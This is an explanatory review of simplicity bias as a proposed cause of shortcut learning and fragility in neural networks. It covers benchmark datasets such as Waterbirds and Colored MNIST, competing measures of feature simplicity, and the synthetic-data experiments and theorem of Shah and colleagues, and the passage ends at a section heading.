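# Simplicity bias as a cause of reliance on spurious features and of fragility in neural networks

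## Spurious features and the claim that simplicity explains them

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard neural-network training to find functions that are simple under some stated measure. Researchers first proposed it as a reason very large networks predict well on data they have not seen. Since about 2020, many have also used it to explain why networks often rely on incidental regularities in their training data, which fail when conditions change, and why tiny changes to an input can overturn their predictions. They argue that the incidental regularity is usually simpler than what the designers wanted the network to recognise, so training settles on the regularity.

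In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, to tell the two kinds apart. On new images with the same mix of backgrounds, it was right 97.3% of the time. On its worst combination of bird and background, it was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

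A *feature* here is a property of the input that can be used to predict the label, such as the shape of a bird or the water behind it. A *core feature* keeps its relation to the label when conditions change in the ways we care about. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not under those changes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Its example is a classifier that has seen cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly in deserts, and that fails on a cow at the beach. A spurious feature becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model relies on it.

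Training images on which the spurious feature agrees with the label form the *majority group*, and those on which it disagrees form the *minority group*. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually a minority group. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training set, and the majority group dominates that average. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data a model is later run on, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) performance is performance on that later data.

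In the bird example, a classifier that used only the background would score 0% on the minority group, so a score of 60% suggests heavy but not exclusive reliance on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

### Three datasets that recur

Waterbirds, the dataset just described, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. Its makers chose which background to paste each bird onto, so they could balance the backgrounds in the test set and measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably.

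CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, a correlation that nobody engineered. ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, which is below chance.

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, is a tinted version of a standard set of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how it is built. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. The experimenter flips a quarter of the labels at random, then colours each digit red or green according to the flipped label, with an error rate of 20% in one half of the training data and 10% in the other. At test time the error rate is 90%, so colour usually indicates the wrong class. A model that used only shape would score 75%, as *Fishr*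 (2021) notes. One that used only colour would score 85% on the pooled training data and 10% at test.

In the Colored MNIST training data, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%, so colour is more likely to be correct when the two disagree. Even an ideal learner with no preference for simplicity would follow colour if it aimed only to minimise errors on the pooled training data. Reliance on colour in Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence of a simplicity bias. Waterbirds is a fairer test because the bird always determines the label, while the background matches the label in only 95% of the training images.

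### When the data do not settle the matter

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: object shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location. The network learned location, so it did very well on new images with the same placement but performed at chance once the objects were moved.

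The training images do not show that shape is the intended feature. Two features that fit the training data equally well also do equally well on test data from the same source, so the usual held-out test cannot distinguish them either. Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training data, and others fit it but fail on similar new data (overfitting). Shortcuts pass both tests but fail under a distribution shift. The intended rule passes all three, so only the third test distinguishes it from a shortcut, and someone has to choose which shift to test.

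Which feature is spurious depends on how the dataset is built. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a flipped version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the unstable one, so ignoring colour would be a mistake.

Any method meant to learn the core feature must therefore use something besides the pooled images and labels. Sagawa and colleagues supply the group of each training image. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the data in separate environments, so that the method can detect that a correlation is unstable if it is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. A preference for simple functions, which is built into the training procedure, can also select between the core and spurious features, and people tend to call the result a shortcut when it selects the spurious one.

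In Waterbirds, the background is strongly but not perfectly correlated with the label. The minority images contradict the background rule, so they provide evidence about which feature is right. A perfect correlation poses a different problem, and results for one case need not hold for the other.

### The loss function and two kinds of margin

Most classifiers train on the *cross-entropy* loss. For two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the *logit*, the network's raw output score before it becomes a probability. The product m = y·f(x) is the *output margin*: positive when the prediction is correct, and large when it is also confident. The loss on one example is

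log(1 + exp(−m)),

and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + exp(m)). Each example's contribution to the update of the weights is the gradient of the logit multiplied by this factor. At m = 0, where the network is undecided, the factor is 0.5. It falls to about 0.12 at m = 2 and to 0.007 at m = 5.

The factor depends only on the size of the margin, not on which feature produced it. Suppose a network classifies a duck on a lake with great confidence because of the lake. That image now adds almost nothing to the gradient, including the part that would have strengthened a response to the duck. This is the core of *gradient starvation*, in which the training signal for one feature weakens because another already classifies the examples correctly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) treats it formally.

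The same formula also implies an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose a network classifies 100 training images, split 95 to 5, using the background alone, with an output margin of 5 on the majority and −5 on the minority. The 95 majority images have a combined weight of about 0.64, while the five minority images have about 4.97, nearly eight times as much. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) uses this effect to explain recovery, proposing that once the shortcut saturates, the relative pull of the minority grows enough to overcome the simplicity bias in capable models. But this pull only favors fitting the minority images, which the network can do either by learning to recognize the bird or by memorizing a handful of pictures. On Waterbirds, ResNet50 trained to convergence classified every training image correctly, including the minority, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on new images from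 the worst group, so at least part of that fit did not generalize.

*Input margin*, by contrast, is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes. It determines whether an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change to an input chosen to make the model err, can succeed. An attack exists if the boundary is closer to an image than the largest change an attacker may make. Researchers measure this with robust accuracy, which counts an example as correct only if no permitted change flips the prediction. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 100 makes every output margin 100 times larger but does not move the boundary. A network can therefore be very confident about an image that lies very close to the boundary.

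### From praise to suspicion

Researchers first used simplicity bias to explain why neural networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that ordinary image networks can fit randomly assigned labels, so these networks have enough capacity to memorize their training data, and limited capacity can't explain why they generalize.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on noise. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong, as one would expect if some fit a common pattern and others do not. With random inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. The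 researchers concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards.

They called a learned function complex when many data points had a differently classified point within a small box around them, so a simple function was one with few small input margins. Later work attributed small input margins to simplicity. Both claims can be true only because they use "simple" in different senses.

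Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied which functions a network computes before any training. Their network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, and could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies differed by many orders of magnitude, and every frequent function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on how well its table of outputs compresses. They called this bias the fundamental source of regularization in deep networks. To extend the result to trained networks, they assumed that *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual training algorithm, picks among the zero-error solutions roughly as random sampling would. They also assumed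 that real-world target functions are simple. On complex targets their small network generalized badly, as the theory predicts.

A year later, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported image experiments in which networks matched shallower networks first and deeper ones later. It also noted that the correct measure of complexity is unclear.

The argument in favour of simplicity bias holds only when the intended function is the simplest one that fits the data. If a simpler rule also fits the training set, such as "water means waterbird", the same bias leads the network away from the intended function. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argued this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using purpose-built datasets. That year, Geirhos and colleagues grouped failures from across the field under the name "shortcut learning". One was a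 pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The researchers also attributed adversarial examples at least partly to shortcuts.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" explains shortcuts by a "Principle of Least Effort", under which networks learn the easiest solution available. Architecture, training data, loss function and optimizer together determine what is easy. The star-and-moon experiment shows how much the architecture matters. A fully connected network can detect location with a weighted sum of pixels, using positive weights in two corners and negative weights in the other two. A convolutional network could not take that shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

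The explanation is circular if the only evidence that a solution was easy is that a network learned it. Geirhos and colleagues list what makes a solution easy as an open problem. They argue for a common cause but do not isolate one, since their paper is a survey with one toy experiment.

### The claim as four links

The causal claim has four parts. Each can fail on its own, and if one does, the explanation fails with it.

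1. *Spurious features tend to be simpler than core features.* This is a claim about datasets, and no study of training can establish it. Grass is plausibly simpler than a cow. But Geirhos and colleagues also count as shortcuts some high-frequency image patterns that people can hardly see, and it is far from obvious that those are simple. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe cases where the unreliable cue is the complex one, so that a preference for simplicity protects the model.

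2. *Training favours the simpler feature.* To test this, an experimenter has to hold predictivity fixed, meaning how reliably each feature indicates the label in training, or else make the simple feature the less reliable one. Otherwise a model may choose the spurious feature because it is the better predictor, as in Colored MNIST.

3. *Once the network has learned the simpler feature, training neglects the others.* Two popular remedies make different bets here. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has learned both and merely weights them badly in its last layer; if that is right for natural images, the strong form of this link is wrong for them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write that both assumptions lack theoretical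 justification, and that the precise mechanism by which models exploit shortcuts is still "not fully understood".

4. *The neglect causes the failures.* A model may do badly on a minority group because it saw 56 examples of it, and it may do badly on blurred photographs because blur damages the core feature as well. For adversarial examples there are rival explanations, among them too little training data and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Shah and colleagues are careful on this point: they write that extreme simplicity bias "could" explain the failures seen in practice, and they offer the extension beyond their own datasets as a conjecture.

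## What makes one feature simpler than another

Testing whether training favours simpler features requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which feature the trained network uses. Researchers have proposed several measures, which sometimes rank the same features differently. Colour and digit shape in Colored MNIST are a convenient pair of features for comparing these measures.

### Counting pieces and dimensions

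Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear (flat) pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to classify as well as that feature allows. They could set this number by hand in their synthetic "slab" data. In Colored MNIST, each image has a red and a green channel, one of which is blank. Adding up the red pixels and subtracting the green ones gives a positive number for red digits and a negative one for green digits, so colour needs only one flat piece. Shape needs more, because no single flat boundary separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 without error.

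The count is hard to apply to photographs because their candidate features are unclear. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) avoid naming features. They take two inputs, keep the part of the first that lies in some small subspace, and replace the rest with the corresponding part of the second. If the network's output stays close to its output for the first input, the network depends only on that subspace. They call this simplicity bias if a separate model can still classify accurately from the part the network ignores. A network that classifies Colored MNIST by colour would depend on a single direction, red minus green, while one that used shape would need many directions.

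This definition describes a trained model, so it cannot rank features before training. Their theorem concerns data with exactly one linearly separable coordinate, meaning that a single threshold along it separates the classes. The model relies on that coordinate because it is linearly separable, not because it has fewer dimensions, since the features the model neglects can also be single coordinates.

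### What an untrained network already contains

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much of a feature is already present in a network with random weights. They passed images through the untrained network and fitted a linear classifier to the activity in its upper layers. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The classifier decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

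They then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. Colour was easier to decode than shape after training on that pair, and shape was easier to decode than texture after training on those two. The less decodable feature sometimes became harder to decode than before training. The ranking from the untrained network therefore predicted which feature would be easier to decode after training, though in only two pairings. Decoding a feature also does not show that the network uses it, since a network can carry information about colour without basing its answers on it.

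A second experiment directly measured which feature a trained network relied on. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried an XOR feature, which depends on whether two bits differ and which no weighted sum can extract. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the experimenters varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%. They then tested the network on data where one feature no longer predicted the label. The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time, so predictivity cannot explain the reliance. Before training, a linear classifier could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR feature only at chance. However, the networks were trained on only 256 examples, and some of the reliance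 on the easy feature may come from having too little data to find the XOR rule.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied a feature's predictivity separately from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

For each example with label y = ±1, they drew two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, from normal distributions with variance 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of z_i then matches the label with probability

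ρ_i = ½(1 + erf(μ_i/√2)),

which is the feature's predictivity. A mean of 1.28 gives 90%. They placed each number along its own random direction w in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied it by an *amplification* α:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

Amplification makes a feature larger in the input without making it more informative. Because the two numbers were correlated within each class, even an optimal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

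An eight-layer network was trained on 3,200 examples, with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 90%. When both features were equally predictive, the network relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. One network shown in detail had a bias of 0.53. With the shortcut at 85% predictivity and 64 times the core feature's amplification, deeper networks were more biased. Networks with only linear layers showed little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. These networks were trained on squared error, so the bias does not depend on cross-entropy loss.

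Each feature in this experiment needs one flat boundary along one direction, so the features are equally simple when measured by number of pieces or dimensions. The nonlinear networks still had a clear preference. Hermann and colleagues also varied *nesting* by passing the core feature through random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. At equal amplification, networks preferred the less nested feature.

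In an image version, the colour of a circle was the shortcut feature and the colour of a square was the core feature. A ResNet-18 was more biased toward the circle with larger circles. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even though its colour was less predictive.

By these standards too, colour in Colored MNIST is more available than digit shape, even though both occupy the same pixels. Recolouring a digit usually changes the input more than replacing it with another digit of the same colour, because recolouring moves all of the ink to the other channel, while replacing the digit leaves some of the ink where it was. Colour is also less nested, because summing the pixel values in each channel recovers it.

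### The kernel-regime explanation

A very wide network whose weights barely move during training behaves like a linear model over features fixed at initialization. In this *kernel regime*, what the network learns depends on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of the inputs. ReLU units output zero for negative values and pass positive ones through unchanged. For a network of these units, the kernel is the product of the two inputs' lengths and a nonlinear function of the angle between them.

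Hermann and colleagues calculated how the learned function responds to a slight rescaling of either feature. In the linear network, the response is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplifications. (Intuitively, a linear model can cancel a larger input by shrinking the matching weight.) In the ReLU network, the sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, and the sign of the difference is the sign of

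α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and class separation (μ). Taken at face value, this means that a shortcut with 85% predictivity (μ = 1.04) needs about 24% more amplification than a core feature with 90% predictivity (μ = 1.28) for the network to be more sensitive to the shortcut. A shortcut with 60% predictivity (μ = 0.25) needs about five times as much amplification as the core feature.

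The proof covers two-layer networks in the kernel regime, assumes little variation within each class, and replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It establishes the direction of the preference but not its size, and a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative could be small. The experiments with finite networks are better evidence that the effect is large enough to matter.

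### Backgrounds in Waterbirds

For photographs, nobody can calculate the amplification from a formula. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. They concluded that the background is more available than the bird. But their optimal classifier weighs the two features by predictivity alone, whereas the network had to learn from 1,200 images what distinguishes the birds, so some of the gap may reflect a shortage of data.

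They also changed the availability of the background directly. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background, or turning the background grey each raised accuracy on the conflicting images. The pattern also appeared when they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This is evidence that size and colour affect which features a network relies on in a semi-natural dataset, though enlarging a bird also makes its details easier to see.

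### When every cue is equally good

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects on a black background. Colour, scale, shape and orientation each determined the label perfectly, so no cue was more predictive than another. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues disagreed. A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer almost always classified these images by colour. The ResNet-20 also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

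On photographs of faces, where the candidate cues were ethnicity, gender and age, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers had not labelled. Outside synthetic data, equalizing the known cues does not remove differences among the others a network might use.

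To explain the ordering, Scimeca and colleagues used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute this in general, so they approximated it with the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet that could fit the labels for one cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

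They connect these numbers to training through a bound from Valle Pérez and colleagues on the probability that randomly drawn weights give a function f:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Functions that rely on a complex cue should therefore occupy very little of the space of possible weights, and training should seldom land on them. The bound is only an upper limit. It implies that complex functions are rare, but a simple function may be rare as well.

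The researchers also measured how stable each cue was. They started from a network that relied on one cue, disturbed its weights, retrained it, and recorded how large a disturbance it took before the network switched to another cue. Colour was the most stable, followed by shape, scale and orientation. This order matches the one from the parameter count, except that shape and scale are swapped.

### Separating complexity from learning order

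Networks usually learn simple features first, so an effect of learning order can be mistaken for an effect of simplicity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated the two effects by training one network to output an easy feature and a hard one separately. The easy feature was the value of a single input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

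They then trained the hard feature to convergence before introducing the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap came from how it was measured. A network can compute the sum of four bits through many different intermediate patterns, and a test that measures only the final answer misses them. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four bits, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases slightly reversed. It remained large for networks that had learned both features together. Much of the apparent preference for simplicity in the representation was therefore due to learning order.

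This imbalance matters when someone reuses the representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of these networks to predict a label that both features indicated equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one, even though the underlying network had learned both.

A network trained on images may learn one feature fastest but represent another most strongly. Networks trained to report colour, texture and shape learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Convolutional networks without residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, represented colour most strongly, while ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly. When the images contained three objects and the labels were binary, ResNets instead favoured colour and texture over shape.

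### Whether the claim is circular

If "simple" means "learned first", no experiment can count against the claim that networks learn simple features first. Availability has the same problem when researchers infer it from a network's behaviour, as Hermann and colleagues first did with the Waterbirds background. Setting a feature's amplification or size directly avoids this problem, because experiments can then contradict the prediction that networks rely on the more amplified feature, as they largely did for linear networks.

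| Measure | What one must train | Colour against shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Nothing, if the features are known | Colour needs one, digit shape more |
| Decodability from an untrained network | A linear classifier on random features | Colour ahead of object shape |
| Amplification, size, nesting | Nothing, if the experimenter sets them | Colour changes more of the input and is less nested; size is equal |
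| Parameters needed | Small networks on each feature alone | 1,200 for colour, 17,600 for object shape |
| Samples needed | Networks on each feature alone | Colour should need fewer |
| Low-dimensional projection | The network under study | One direction for a colour-based network, many for a shape-based one |
| Strength of representation | The network under study | Depends on architecture and task |

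Measures of simplicity that require training a network on each feature alone are only partly independent of the outcome they predict. A network's performance on colour alone and on shape alone does not logically determine which it will use when both are present, so the prediction could be wrong. But the measure and the outcome both depend on the same type of network. If ResNets need many parameters to fit orientation, the cause may be something about ResNets rather than about orientation.

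The amount of data needed to learn a feature depends on the learner as well as the feature. Lampinen and colleagues list needing more data to generalize as one of several overlapping ways in which their odd-or-even feature is harder. With 32 input bits, there are 32 possible single-bit rules and 35,960 possible rules based on whether the sum of four bits is odd or even. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. A learner that could check every candidate would usually find the right single bit after about 10 examples and the right set of four after about 20. Any much larger gap in a neural network comes from how the network searches for the rule, not from how much information the rule contains.

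Apart from size, every measure that can be taken before the features compete in training ranks colour as simpler than digit shape. Colored MNIST therefore cannot be used to tell which of these measures governs what networks learn. Cases where the measures conflict are more informative, and texture is one of them. Hermann and Lampinen found texture harder than shape to decode from untrained networks, and their trained networks favoured shape. Yet standard networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify photographs by texture. The textures in those photographs may be more predictive than the synthetic ones, or may cover more of the image. If neither property has been measured, calling texture the simpler feature because ImageNet networks use it would again be circular.

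## Networks that use only the simplest feature

It is hard to tell which of two features in a photograph is simpler, or how well each predicts the label. Shah and colleagues avoided both problems by building datasets in which they set the complexity and predictivity of every feature. On most of these datasets, the trained networks did not respond to the more complex features at all. This result is the main evidence for *extreme simplicity bias*, meaning exclusive reliance on the simplest predictive feature.

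### Data with known complexity

Each example in the synthetic data is made up of blocks, and each block is a single number whose distribution depends on the label. In a *linear* block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero separates them. A *noisy linear* block is the same, except that a fraction p of the examples fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever their label. A threshold gets half of those right by chance, so the block allows an accuracy of at most 1 − p/2.

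In a *k-slab* block, the two classes alternate along the line in k separate regions. With three slabs, the negatives are in the middle and the positives on both sides, so a classifier needs two thresholds. Five slabs need four, and seven need six. The linear and slab blocks all span −1 to 1 and leave a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring regions, so no block is easier to use merely because its classes are further apart.

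Shah and colleagues combined these blocks into inputs of 50 numbers. One dataset has one linear block and 49 five-slab blocks, and another has one five-slab block and 49 seven-slab blocks. Each block alone determines the label, and the blocks are independent once the label is fixed. The researchers also rotated the inputs at random so that no single number corresponds to a feature.

Each image in MNIST-CIFAR, an image version of the dataset, has a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Images in one class combine a zero with an automobile, and images in the other combine a one with a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear block, and the photograph corresponds to the slabs.

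### Shuffling one feature at a time

When every feature predicts the label, ordinary test accuracy doesn't show which ones a network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore shuffled some of the features, replacing their values in each test example with those from another example drawn at random, and left the other features and the label unchanged. Performance drops if the network relies on the shuffled features and stays the same if it doesn't respond to them.

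They measured performance by accuracy and AUC. AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well the logits rank positive examples above negative ones. With balanced classes, a perfect ranking scores 1.0 and a random one about 0.5.

AUC can detect a weak response that accuracy misses. Suppose two features each take the values +1 and −1 and both match the label, and a network's logit is ten times the simple feature plus the complex feature. The sign of the logit always follows the simple feature, so shuffling the simple feature lowers accuracy to 50% and shuffling the complex one leaves it at 100%, just as if the network did not respond to the complex feature. But with the simple feature shuffled, the complex feature still raises the logits of positives relative to negatives, and the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 after this shuffle is therefore much stronger evidence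 than an accuracy of 50% that the network does not use the complex feature.

### When every feature is perfectly predictive

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the two synthetic datasets. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51. Shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.00 and barely changed the distribution of the logits. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so neither limited capacity nor a shortage of data explains why the original networks did not use them.

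The networks also preferred the simplest feature when no feature was linear. In the second dataset, they used the feature that needs four thresholds and ignored the features that need six.

Changing the optimizer, the activation function, the amount of dropout or the scale of the initial weights made no difference. The effect also does not require many complex features, a question raised in the meta-review of Shah and colleagues' paper (the conference's summary of its referees' reports). With one linear and one seven-slab feature, shuffling the linear feature still gave an AUC of 0.51, close to chance.

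The starting weights did affect which features the network used. The researchers took a network that already relied on seven-slab features, blended its weights with random ones, and trained the result on data that also contained a linear feature. When at least half of the blend was random, the trained network relied only on the linear feature. When less of it was random, the network still relied on the slabs, though much less than before. Even the unblended network came to use the linear feature as well. Learning the complex feature first therefore gives partial protection against relying only on the simple one, which is consistent with the effect of learning order that Lampinen and colleagues found.

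On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks did not use the photographs. Shuffling the photographs left the AUC at 1.00, while shuffling the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54 across three choices of digits and objects. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In all these datasets, the simplest feature always predicts the correct label, but more than one rule fits the training data, as in the star-and-moon experiment. The networks learn the simpler rule.

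### When the simplest feature is sometimes wrong

Shah and colleagues ran a harder test on data with one noisy linear feature (p = 0.1) and 49 clean seven-slab features. The linear feature alone allows 95% accuracy and any one of the slab features allows 100%, so the complex features fit the training data better. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples. For each size, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

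The selected networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data. Shuffling the noisy feature lowered their accuracy to 50%. Without that feature in the data, the same architectures learned the slabs and reached about 100%. Adding a simple but imperfect feature thus made the networks less accurate even on new data from the same distribution.

The networks memorized most of the training examples that the simple feature gets wrong. A threshold on that feature misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, whereas the networks reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%, misclassifying roughly 40 to 640. What they learned from the exceptions did not carry over to new data. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, training and test accuracy both stayed at 95% even after ten million updates.

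In this experiment, the networks either misclassified the exceptions or memorized them, and never learned the rule that would have covered every case. ResNet50 did something similar with the minority images in Waterbirds. The memorization qualifies the claim that the networks do not respond to complex features. To memorize an example, a network must respond to something specific to that example, which may include its slab values. The shuffling test shows only that the networks learned nothing from the slabs that helped them classify new examples.

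### A theorem about one linear and one slab coordinate

Shah and colleagues also proved that training can produce this outcome on a simplified dataset with d input coordinates. The first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a three-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive examples. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random noise.

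The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j · ReLU(w_j · x).

The output weights v_j are fixed at ±1/√k, and training changes only the hidden weights w_j, which start close to zero. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which becomes zero once the output margin reaches 1. The number of training examples must be at least of order d², and each step uses a fresh batch.

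With high probability, the test error after training is close to zero, and the weights of every hidden unit satisfy

|w_1j| ≈ 2/√k and |w_2j| = O(1/(√(dk) · log d)).

The weight on the linear coordinate is at least about √d times as large as the weight on the slab coordinate. The slab weight hardly moves from its random starting value.

In the proof, this happens because the gradient of the hinge loss with respect to the network's output has constant size until an example's margin reaches 1. A hidden unit's weight on a coordinate therefore changes in proportion to the average of that coordinate times the label, over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear coordinate this product is always +1, so every step moves the weight in the same direction.

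For the slab coordinate, negative examples have value 0 and don't affect the weight. Positive examples at +1 push the weight up, and those at −1 push it down. These two pushes nearly cancel unless the unit already leans to one side, and at the start it hardly does. After about 4/η steps, where η is the step size, the linear coordinate alone has brought the output margins close to 1. The loss is then almost zero, and the slab weight has had little time to grow.

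This account depends on training stopping. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the theorem does not show what happens if training continues. The classes also lie twice as far apart on the linear coordinate (from −1 to +1) as on the slab coordinate (from 0 to ±1). Shah and colleagues write that the result also holds when the linear coordinate has a much smaller gap than the slab coordinate, but their proof uses the values above.

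The theorem's most serious limitation is how large d must be. One step of the proof requires d to be at least exp((8c/η)²), where c is a constant and η is the step size. The meta-review of Shah and colleagues' paper used c = 10 and η = 1, an unrealistically large step size, and still obtained exp(6,400), a number with about 2,780 digits. The theorem describes a mechanism but does not cover any network that anyone could train. The evidence for ordinary values of d comes from the experiments.

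### Ensembles of networks with the same preference

An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, which often improves accuracy because the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested whether ensembles also use the neglected features. Their training set was small enough for single networks to overfit.

When all features were five-slab blocks, and so equally simple, networks with different random starting weights relied on different blocks. Single networks scored about 75% on test data. Ensembles of five scored about 15 percentage points higher than single networks, and ensembles of ten about 20 points higher.

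The researchers then used a noisy linear feature with p = 0.5, which allows 75% accuracy, alongside clean seven-slab features. Every network relied on the noisy linear feature and misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks also had 75% accuracy. Different random starting weights can thus lead networks to use different features of equal complexity, but in this experiment they did not lead any network to use a more complex one. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, did not make the networks use the complex features either.

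### What constructed data can establish

One referee of the paper by Shah and colleagues objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a given preference does harm. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm is best on every problem. The meta-reviewer repeated the point and added that the paper contains no evidence of harm on natural images.

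The objection is sound against the general claim that simplicity bias hurts generalization, but weaker against the finding about what networks do. The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that a network will ignore 249 perfect features, or that it will rely on a feature that is right 95% of the time instead of 49 learnable features that are always right. These experimental results measure how strong the bias is, and they could have come out differently. Whether natural data contain features that differ in simplicity as sharply as a line and seven slabs is a separate question.

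The referee also pointed out that nobody had shown digits to be simpler than photographs, though this is plausible. The paper's measure of simplicity, the number of linear pieces, applies to the synthetic blocks by construction, but the researchers did not compute it for MNIST-CIFAR. The meta-reviewer asked whether a "feature" of a natural image would be a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter.

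### A definition that does not name features

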